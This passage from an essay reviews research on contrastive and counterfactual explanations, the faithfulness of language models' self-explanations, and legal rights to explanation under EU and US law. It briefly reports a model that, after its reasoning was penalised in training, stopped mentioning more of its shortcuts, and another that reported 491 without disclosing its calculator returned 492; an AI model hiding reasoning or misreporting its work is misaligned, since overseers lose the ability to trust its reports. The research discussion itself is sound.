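A contrastive answer might have the same effect as the warning. If someone asks why the model priced this apartment much higher than a one-bathroom apartment of the same size, the answer is that the bathrooms account for the whole difference. The experiments didn't test this, but they do provide one example of weights helping to reveal a mistake, since the researchers designed the misleading apartments by reading the weights. Unlike the participants, the researchers were looking for faults and had plenty of time.

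### What people prefer

In Winikoff's study, 104 participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each person received contrastive explanations, full explanations or none. Median trust in the robot, on a five-point scale, was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17.

However, neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations can reduce trust, so the contrastive ones may have done better mainly because they were shorter. The study measured understanding only through people's ratings of their own understanding, which differed significantly between contrastive and full explanations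 in just one situation.

When participants saw both kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, found more support for full explanations. In their survey, 698 people each read about one AI decision and ranked six styles of explanation. Overall, people ranked a full list of causes highest for being sufficient, understandable, trustworthy and useful. For refused loans, however, they favoured a counterfactual explanation and a comparison with a successful applicant, perhaps because they wanted to know how to get a different result.

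People who rank a full list next to shorter explanations can see what the shorter ones omit, which gives the full list an advantage it wouldn't have if they saw it alone. In Anik and Bunt's *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), participants also preferred detailed explanations of a system's training data, despite the greater mental effort, and felt that they understood more. But that feeling may not reflect what people have learned. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

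### Working out the unstated foil

In one of Winikoff's situations, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with throwing the pancake into the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People tended to prefer the full explanation. Winikoff suggests this was probably because they had never thought of throwing the pancake, and so weren't asking why the robot used a spatula instead.

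In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people infer which foil an asker has in mind. They recruited 200 people and wrote 15 short stories, three versions each of five scenarios. One group of about 50 read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the asker meant from three options. The other three groups read the same stories and chose from three alternative events. One group chose what could happen next, another what was closest to what had happened, and the third what could have happened instead.

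The researchers then compared how often each group chose each option. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (r = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation), followed by closeness (0.62) and what people had expected beforehand (0.58).

In one version of the window story, what a reader expects beforehand may differ from the alternative that seems obvious afterwards. Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to do something about it. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader may infer that she was hot too, or wanted to do Frank a favour. The obvious alternative is then for Sally to have turned on the air conditioning.

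The three judgements overlap a good deal, so the study can't fully separate them. Those made before and after the outcome correlated at 0.86. Still, when Besch and Gerstenberg tried to predict individual choices of foil, prior expectations did worse than treating all three options as equally likely, while judgements made in hindsight did much better. A program may therefore answer the wrong question if its foil is the most expected output or, as in the search for pertinent negatives, the class that is easiest to reach.

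Nobody in the study asks a real question, so it measures which foil participants agree on, and they could all be wrong about what an asker meant. The questions are also written, which removes spoken emphasis as a clue. Someone who says "Why did *Sally* open the window?" is probably comparing Sally with Frank.

#### Language models as listeners

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, with 50 attempts at each question. The foil Llama-3.1-70B chose most often was also people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 stories, compared with 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing among three options would match people in about five stories, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. Even the two larger models spread their choices across the options quite differently from people.

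The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first. GPT-5.2 is also several versions old, so these figures may underestimate what current systems can do. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend that people state the foil when they ask a chatbot why something happened.

If nobody states a foil, Winikoff's method compares the agent's choice with every alternative it could have taken and includes anything that would help to explain the choice against at least one of them. This avoids leaving out a reason the asker needs, but it can make the answer as long as the full explanation. In the coffee example, the answer has two parts if the foil is using a colleague's card. If the asker might also have meant going to the coffee shop, the answer has all six parts of the full explanation.

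### Which account suits which task

A complete account is better for predicting what a system will do if people can use it without much work. People coped well with a ten-leaf tree, in which they followed one branch at a time, but badly with eight weights, all of which they had to combine. The larger the system, the shorter contrastive accounts are compared with complete ones, but none of these studies found that contrastive accounts helped people predict better.

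Explanations that draw a contrast with a common mistake have the best evidence for improving people's own judgement. They require knowing which mistakes people tend to make, and they are risky when the system's advice may be wrong. In that case, people should probably make their own decision first, or at least get a warning when a case is unusual.

People who want a different outcome may prefer a counterfactual explanation, as those who read about a refused loan did, but they are likely to infer too much from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that people who act on such an explanation make assumptions about how the model behaves elsewhere. An applicant who hears that £10,000 more income would have secured the loan will probably assume that £12,000 more would too, and that a small change in her savings wouldn't matter. With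 a complex model, either assumption can be false. The explainer could prevent this mistake by giving a range in which the model always approves the loan, such as any income above £40,000 with debts unchanged. This would make the contrastive explanation a little more complete.

Prior knowledge probably matters as much as the task, although none of these experiments varied it directly. Contrastive explanations save effort for people who already know what the system is being compared with. The maze players had to memorise Alice's policy first, but a doctor already knows the standard treatment. Buçinca and colleagues cite research by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians wanted AI systems to compare their suggestions with existing standards of care. A medical student who hasn't yet learned those standards would need the full account.

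## Whether a language model's contrastive answers are true of it

Asking a chatbot why it recommended surgery rather than physiotherapy produces a fluent answer and takes far less work than searching for a counterfactual or subtracting the evidence for the foil. But a language model writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text, and it learned to write reasons from people explaining their own decisions. It may therefore give the reason a person would have had, even if something else determined its choice.

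### Plausible answers and faithful ones

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. When they asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered no.

The explanation of the first answer is plausible, meaning that people find it factually correct and coherent. It doesn't seem faithful, because a model that relied on the scarcity of pork should have answered yes both times. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that nobody has true explanations to compare a model's with, so researchers usually have to judge faithfulness from how the model behaves.

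Contrastive answers are easier than most to check by changing the input, because they often name something that the rejected option lacked. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a flat is that the listing didn't mention a lift, we can add a lift to the listing and ask again.

### Supplying what was missing

Rastogi (2026) ran this test on several small open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to say whether the director of *The Hole* (1960) or of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. Given short profiles of six films, it chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When Rastogi asked which option it had ruled out and why, it said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, because the profile didn't mention the director's death.

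Rastogi then took a sentence from another film's profile, changed its subject and added it to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*, which now falsely stated that the director had died in 2010. The only problem the model had cited was that the profile didn't mention a death, and the added sentence mentioned one.

To test whether any added sentence would have had the same effect, Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, and put both sentences into the profile of a film that the model hadn't mentioned. Each time, the model answered the question again without its earlier answer in context.

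| Added sentence | Profile | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* (the named rival) | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| Chilean football | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director died in 2010 | *The Subterraneans* (not mentioned) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Chilean football | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

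The stated reason seems to have mattered here, and the model cited the new sentence when it switched. The reason was still a bad one, because the question was about two films and *The Hole in the Wall* was neither of them. An explanation can be faithful to a model that reasons badly, and is then useful because it exposes the bad reasoning.

Most of the evidence is less clear-cut than this example. Rastogi's first main run used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and gave them four options per question. In 25 of about 380 questions, only the missing fact moved the choice to the rival, and in 7 only the irrelevant sentence did. Dividing 25 by 7 gives an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26), which was significant after correction for the study's twelve comparisons. The absolute difference was small, at about five extra switches per hundred questions.

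The result did not replicate on three other models, where the counts were 10 and 6. All three belong to the Qwen family or build on it, and the sample was too small to establish that they behave differently from the original three. When the original models had six options instead of four, the counts were 32 and 15, a difference that was not significant after correction.

The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to an option's profile. In 36 questions of the six-option run, the sentence made the model switch to the edited option only when that option was the named rival, and in 9 only when it was the unmentioned option. This may be because the rival is usually the model's second choice. Before any edit, the models gave the rival an average probability of 14%, compared with 6% for the unmentioned option, so a smaller disturbance might be enough to make them switch to it.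 Rastogi tried to test this by comparing options that started out about equally likely, but too few cases remained to settle it. Whatever the cause, somebody who adds the missing fact, sees the model switch and stops there may credit the stated reason with an effect that any edit would have had.

The missing facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. In the one-third of cases where the two were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio in the first run fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Rastogi concludes that the comparisons bound an effect but do not establish one.

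The test is better at supporting a stated reason than at ruling one out. On questions that compared dates, supplying the missing fact moved the model's choice to the rival only about one time in ten, but the other nine explanations could still be true. If the question is whose director died later, and the new sentence gives an early date for the rival's director, the model should keep its first choice. The missing date may also have been only one of several reasons the model rejected the rival, just as removing the bee's stinger wasn't enough to turn it into a Fly.

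In about 32% of the model's rejections that named a specific defect, the stated reason was that the profile lacked something it actually contained. A user could catch these errors by reading the profile. The experiment excluded them because there was no missing information to add, so its results cover only complaints that were true of the text.

The models may also not have had these reasons before Rastogi asked for them. In a pilot with 40 questions, the models explained why they had rejected a rival answer 20.8% of the time without a request and 72.5% of the time with one, but their accuracy was the same. Asking again also produces a second decision, so a changed answer can't prove what caused the first one. People have the same problem. Rastogi cites an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which people chose between photographs of faces and then received the one they had rejected.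 At most 26% noticed, and the rest justified a choice they hadn't made.

This is a single study by one independent researcher. It used one set of questions and models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Scoring the answers was also difficult. An early version of the scoring program recorded the rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check. If Rastogi had not found the error, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

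### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A user can also ask what change to the input would have led the model to give the other answer. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would have made the risk low, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have. The doctor can check this by describing the same patient with a blood pressure of 110 in a new conversation.

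Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on this kind of question. They used three simplified tasks, about heart disease, incomes and house prices, each with only two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible combinations of values. They could therefore ask each model about every combination and find the smallest change that would reverse each answer, which is almost never possible with real data.

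When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models' suggestions usually reversed the answer but changed much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was right every time, yet on heart disease it overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the full range of the data. When it had to say what would have put a house above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house the task allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer is true but uninformative, because the person who asked already knew that very large houses are expensive.

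When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models made the opposite mistake and often suggested changes too small to reverse the answer. On the income task, the average share of suggestions that reversed it fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task. A doctor who relied on such an answer might tell a patient that a small reduction in blood pressure would change the prediction when it wouldn't.

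Of the possible causes Mayne and colleagues examined, the most likely is that the models don't predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to do this, and it often wrote as if the task concerned some other system that it couldn't examine. Explicitly telling the model to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem, because the stronger models could measure the size of a change almost perfectly. Inconsistency wasn't either, because when the researchers reworded one model's income question in 50 ways, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

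A search program avoids this problem because it tests each candidate on the model before reporting it. A language model that can query a fresh copy of itself could do the same, but the explanation would then be accurate because of the search.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

The BLT example comes from a larger experiment in which people read explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and worked out what each one implied about related yes-or-no questions. Their conclusions matched the models' answers about 80% of the time. Ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the model's answers (0.01), although raters agreed with one another about plausibility to some extent (0.39). Chen and colleagues infer that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more accurate.

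It is hard to tell whether 80% is good without knowing how well people would have predicted from the first answer alone. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made that comparison for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. (All three were leading models early in 2026 but have since had more capable successors.) Each model answered a question about, say, a patient's risk of heart disease and explained its answer. Five other AI models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

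gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain would be 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Gains were smaller for moral dilemmas (6%) than for predictions of diabetes (43%).

This result is more favourable than the one Chen and colleagues reported, but the two studies are compatible because an explanation can improve predictions and still lead to many wrong ones.

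Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. The gain fell for every family of models, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. They take this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that others lack. That may be right, but explanations from other models, which had no such knowledge, still produced about nine tenths of the gain, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole gain as a sign of introspection. Models that learn from similar text probably use similar criteria, so one model's explanation may often be roughly true of another.

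For the leading models, between 6% and 9% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 responded in much the same way.

People may benefit less than AI predictors do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports that GPT-4's explanations raised the accuracy of 28 volunteers from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The same study used two AI judges, whose accuracy improved by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average. The judges could decline to guess, so some of their improvement may have come from answering more often. Some volunteers switched from a right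 answer to a wrong one after reading the explanation. One learned that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that it would call police work dangerous. With so few volunteers, the small gain in accuracy is uncertain, but their confidence rose much more than their accuracy did.

### Hypotheses or persuasive text

One reading of this evidence is that a model's contrastive answers are useful hypotheses. They are specific, anyone can get one by asking, and checking one may take only a few more questions. Even the failures are informative, since GPT-5.2's appeal to inaction gave the researchers a specific principle to test. On this reading, it doesn't matter much that models often misdescribe themselves, as long as nobody acts on an answer without checking it.

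On a less charitable reading, these answers are persuasive text, and only evidence from a model's internals can establish why it made a choice. Behavioural tests are limited here. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, cites an argument by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank that many such tests measure self-consistency, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. A model might switch to *The Hole in the Wall* when the missing date appears, even if the date's absence played no part in its first decision.

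Training can also widen the gap between what models do and what they write. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that penalising a model's written reasoning in a small training run raised the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention from 11.2% to 36.4%.

I think the first reading is right about the reasons a model states, and the second is more persuasive about the reasons it leaves out. A contrastive explanation is supposed to cite what made the difference, so it implies that the things it omits did not. Both claims are testable, since changing what the answer cites should be able to change the choice, and changing what it omits should not. The second claim failed when the researchers swapped the men and women. But an answer usually cites one or two things and omits thousands, and nobody can vary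 them all. Tools such as attribution graphs can suggest which omissions to examine, as they did when a model reported 491 without mentioning that its calculator had returned 492.

Evidence from a model's internals can't replace behavioural checks, though, because most users can't access the model's activations, and even researchers with access can explain only some outputs. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations that nobody can check for consistency.

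*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model's answers to the same question may vary randomly, so a single changed answer proves little. Rastogi avoided this problem by making the models always choose their most probable next token, and their answers never changed when the text stayed the same. Mayne and colleagues calculated that, for two models whose answers did vary, randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall from perfect prediction.

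A doctor who uses a chatbot can't control its token sampling, but can describe the same patient with lower blood pressure in several new conversations and count how often the prediction reverses. It would also help to change an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's eye colour, to see whether that reverses the prediction just as often.

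## What is owed to a person affected by a decision

People turned down because of an automated score usually can't check an explanation by changing the details and asking again, as a doctor can with a chatbot, because the company that runs the model doesn't let them query it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman the courts call CK a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a firm that sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. CK demanded an explanation, and the dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what companies must tell people in her position.

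D&B had already given CK a score that showed very good credit standing, and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. Both were easy to understand, but neither fitted the refusal. The Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that D&B's information did not match the facts.

### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed their counterfactual search with such disputes in mind. They argued that a counterfactual explanation can help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a better result next time. It doesn't reveal the model's inner workings, so the company can keep its trade secrets and the applicant doesn't have to learn machine learning.

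Suppose D&B had told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. That would have been far more useful than what she got, because she would have learned that her address history counted. She could then have objected if D&B had the wrong moving date, or waited if the date was right.

But a counterfactual gives grounds for objection only if it mentions the contestable part. If CK's file had also contained an unpaid bill that wasn't hers, she might never have heard about it, because the address was the easier way to pass. The advice about next time may also stop working if the company retrains its model before she reapplies. It may then refuse her again, even though its first explanation was true.

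Critics worry more that an explanation can hide an unfair rule. Suppose a lender approves men who earn at least €25,000 and women who earn at least €30,000. A woman who earns €27,000 would have got the loan if she had earned €3,000 more or if she had been a man. She could use the first fact to get a loan next year and the second to bring a discrimination claim. If the lender mentions only the first, its explanation is true but hides the rule she would most want to challenge. If the lender's software lists only changes that applicants can realistically make, it will hide that rule from every woman the lender refuses.

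In their later paper, Mittelstadt and colleagues name two questions that an affected person may have: whether the system is treating them fairly, and what they could do differently next time. A counterfactual about the woman's income answers only the second. Fairness depends on how the lender treats other people, so she would need to ask why it refused her rather than a man on the same salary. That question is also contrastive, but the lender chose the wrong foil on her behalf.

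The same paper concedes that an explanation of one decision is not evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable. Mittelstadt and colleagues were writing about simplified models of a small region of cases, but a single counterfactual covers even less. An auditor would therefore learn little from one refusal letter, but might learn more from five hundred. In the invented example, the men's letters would all give a figure of €25,000 and the women's €30,000, and anyone who sorted them by sex would see the problem. A real model uses many features, so the letters would cite different ones and the pattern would be harder to find. An auditor with access to the model would do better to submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex.

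### What the Court of Justice required

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in wholly automated decisions that seriously affect them. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had not given CK this information, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. CK went to court again.

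This second court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose at least four things:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. This comes close to a complete account, since anyone with the formula and the ranges could use other people's data to work out their scores.

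The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the system is. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to what the system did, and D&B's account seems to have failed this requirement. Merely handing over a complex formula, or describing every step in detail, doesn't meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that if the two results did differ, CK was entitled to an explanation of the difference. In effect, she could ask why D&B had rated her as not creditworthy rather than very good.

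The Court said that the Austrian court *could* find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This permits counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them, and the Court didn't specify which data to vary or who should choose. A single counterfactual may not be enough, because the Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. For example, the woman who is told that she needed €3,000 more doesn't learn that the lender used her sex.

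How much more a company must add is debatable. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which isn't binding, people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how it used them. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, the duty arguably extends to how raw data become feature values and how those values become scores. If so, CK would get much of what the expert wanted, in plainer language.

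The Court held that the right is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. By that standard, advice on how to pass next time is welcome but secondary, and an explanation is inadequate if it hides the part of a rule that the person could contest, even if every sentence in it is true.

D&B had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a company's secrets. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list.

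### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

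Before the Act was adopted, a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to an explanation, but concluded that the new right could still be useful. One difference is that Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be wholly automated, so it could cover a loan refusal by a bank employee who considered an AI system's score.

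Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change that date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. But the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 most of the rules for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers, including the rule that classifies them as high-risk. Credit assessment is among the postponed uses, according to the National Law Review, so refused borrowers probably can't make much use of the right before December 2027.

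The amended AI Act exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the postponed rules apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. On its face, the exemption means a bank could start using a scoring system in 2027, leave its design unchanged, and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR would still apply to the bank's wholly automated decisions.

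### The American duty to give reasons

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score isn't enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for denying credit, even if the applicant may not see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with creditworthiness. This puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, since a lender can't substitute a more sensible-sounding reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or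 how much longer it should have been. An applicant may therefore learn less than she would from a counterfactual.

The reasons also depend on the foil, the group with which the lender chooses to compare the applicant. The commentary accepts several methods of selecting reasons and describes two. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

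| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for payment history | Applicant's shortfalls | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 35 | 40 | 15 and 10 | Income |
| All applicants | 40 | 60 | 20 and 30 | Payment history |

Both reasons would be acceptable, but they would lead the applicant to do different things. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation suggests that such disagreements could be common. A lender could reduce the problem by naming the comparison group in its letter.

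### Simplifying to win trust

European and American applicants are supposed to receive a short explanation, so someone has to decide what to leave out. Gilpin and colleagues treat this as an ethical question, drawing on a warning by Bernease Herman. Herman argues that people asked to judge explanations tend to favour simpler ones, so researchers who rely on those judgements may build systems that are persuasive rather than transparent. Ahn and Alikhani's survey suggests that people do prefer simpler explanations for refused loans, though the preference isn't universal.

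Herman asks when it becomes unethical to manipulate an explanation to persuade people. Gilpin and colleagues answer that it is wrong to present a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand its limits, and worse to optimise it to hide undesirable features of the system. They point out that users may then be justified in drawing dangerous or unfounded conclusions. If the woman who earns €27,000 concludes from her letter that only her income stood in the way, her reasoning is sound and the lender is at fault.

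This principle covers only simplification meant to increase trust. A lender could reply that it had shortened the letter to comply with the law, but the letter would mislead her just as much. It seems better to judge a simplified explanation by what the reader can find out about its limits, whatever the writer's motive. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that people need to know where such an explanation is reliable, where it breaks down, and where its accuracy is uncertain.

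A refusal letter could meet much of this standard with a few sentences stating that the advice assumes nothing else in the applicant's record changes, that the lender may update its model before she reapplies, and that the model also used her age, sex and address. She would then know what to ask about, though not how much her sex mattered.

Suzuki and Wang proved that explanations of complex systems can't be both short and completely faithful. They therefore recommend that industry and public institutions design AI governance on the premise that explanations will always be incomplete, and that researchers aim to explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application. This fits with the Court's rejection of formulas and step-by-step descriptions. Combined with Gilpin and colleagues' principle, it also implies that explainers should routinely disclose the limits of their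 explanations.

But "always" is too strong as advice for lenders. Suzuki and Wang's result hardly constrains explanations of yes-or-no decisions, and some lenders could use a scoring rule that fits on a page. If regulators assumed that every explanation had to be incomplete, they would excuse lenders that chose an opaque model they did not need.

The proof also doesn't establish which parts matter. The lender might think income matters most because applicants can change it, while the woman might think the different threshold for men matters most because it is unjust.

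### Giving each person a different account

One way to settle this is to give different audiences different explanations. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt counts developers, professionals who work with a system, and people affected by its outputs among the audiences for explanations.

The chapter also cites six kinds of explanation set out by the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute. They cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for the system, the data it used, its fairness, its safety and performance, and its effects on society.

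In the invented example, the applicant could receive a plain letter, an auditor could compare approvals for men and women, and the developers could work with the full model. This removes the conflict over what form an explanation should take, because the applicant doesn't have to read a formula and a regulator doesn't have to rely on a counterfactual alone.

The conflict over content remains, because the applicant's question about fairness is left to an auditor. She can get an answer only if an auditor investigates and somebody tells her the result. The lender may have good reasons to withhold the full rule from her. Mittelstadt lists the risks to commercial secrets and the chance that people will game the system, but also the danger that companies will use deceptive explanations to exploit people's trust. A lender shouldn't be the only judge of which risk is greater.

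EU law rightly gives that decision to regulators and courts, but they usually get involved only after somebody complains. CK won her first case in October 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice told the Austrian court how to interpret the law, and that court still had to decide what D&B must disclose. Few people would keep going that long over a €10 phone contract, so most will see only the explanation the company first chose to give.

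Regulators can also act without a complaint from an applicant. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems. The EU's AI Office can order operators of the systems it supervises itself to provide access and explanations. These powers work only if the records exist. Mittelstadt notes that nobody can compute an explanation after the decision without the right data, so the duty to keep records matters as much as the duty to explain.

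A court could also let an applicant's own expert examine a scoring rule without publishing it, a middle course between telling the applicant everything and telling only a regulator. The EU's trade secrets directive allows something similar in the court proceedings it covers, where judges can restrict confidential documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Court of Justice didn't require such an arrangement for people in CK's position, but its case-by-case approach leaves room for national courts to try it.

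Whichever arrangement a court chooses, somebody independent of the company has to see both the short account and the full one. CK couldn't have discovered from her score alone that it conflicted with the assessment the phone operator had used. Checking that the two accounts agree might not catch the lender with different thresholds for men and women, because its letters about income would be consistent with its full rule. The reviewer would also have to ask what the letters left out and have the power to make the lender add it.
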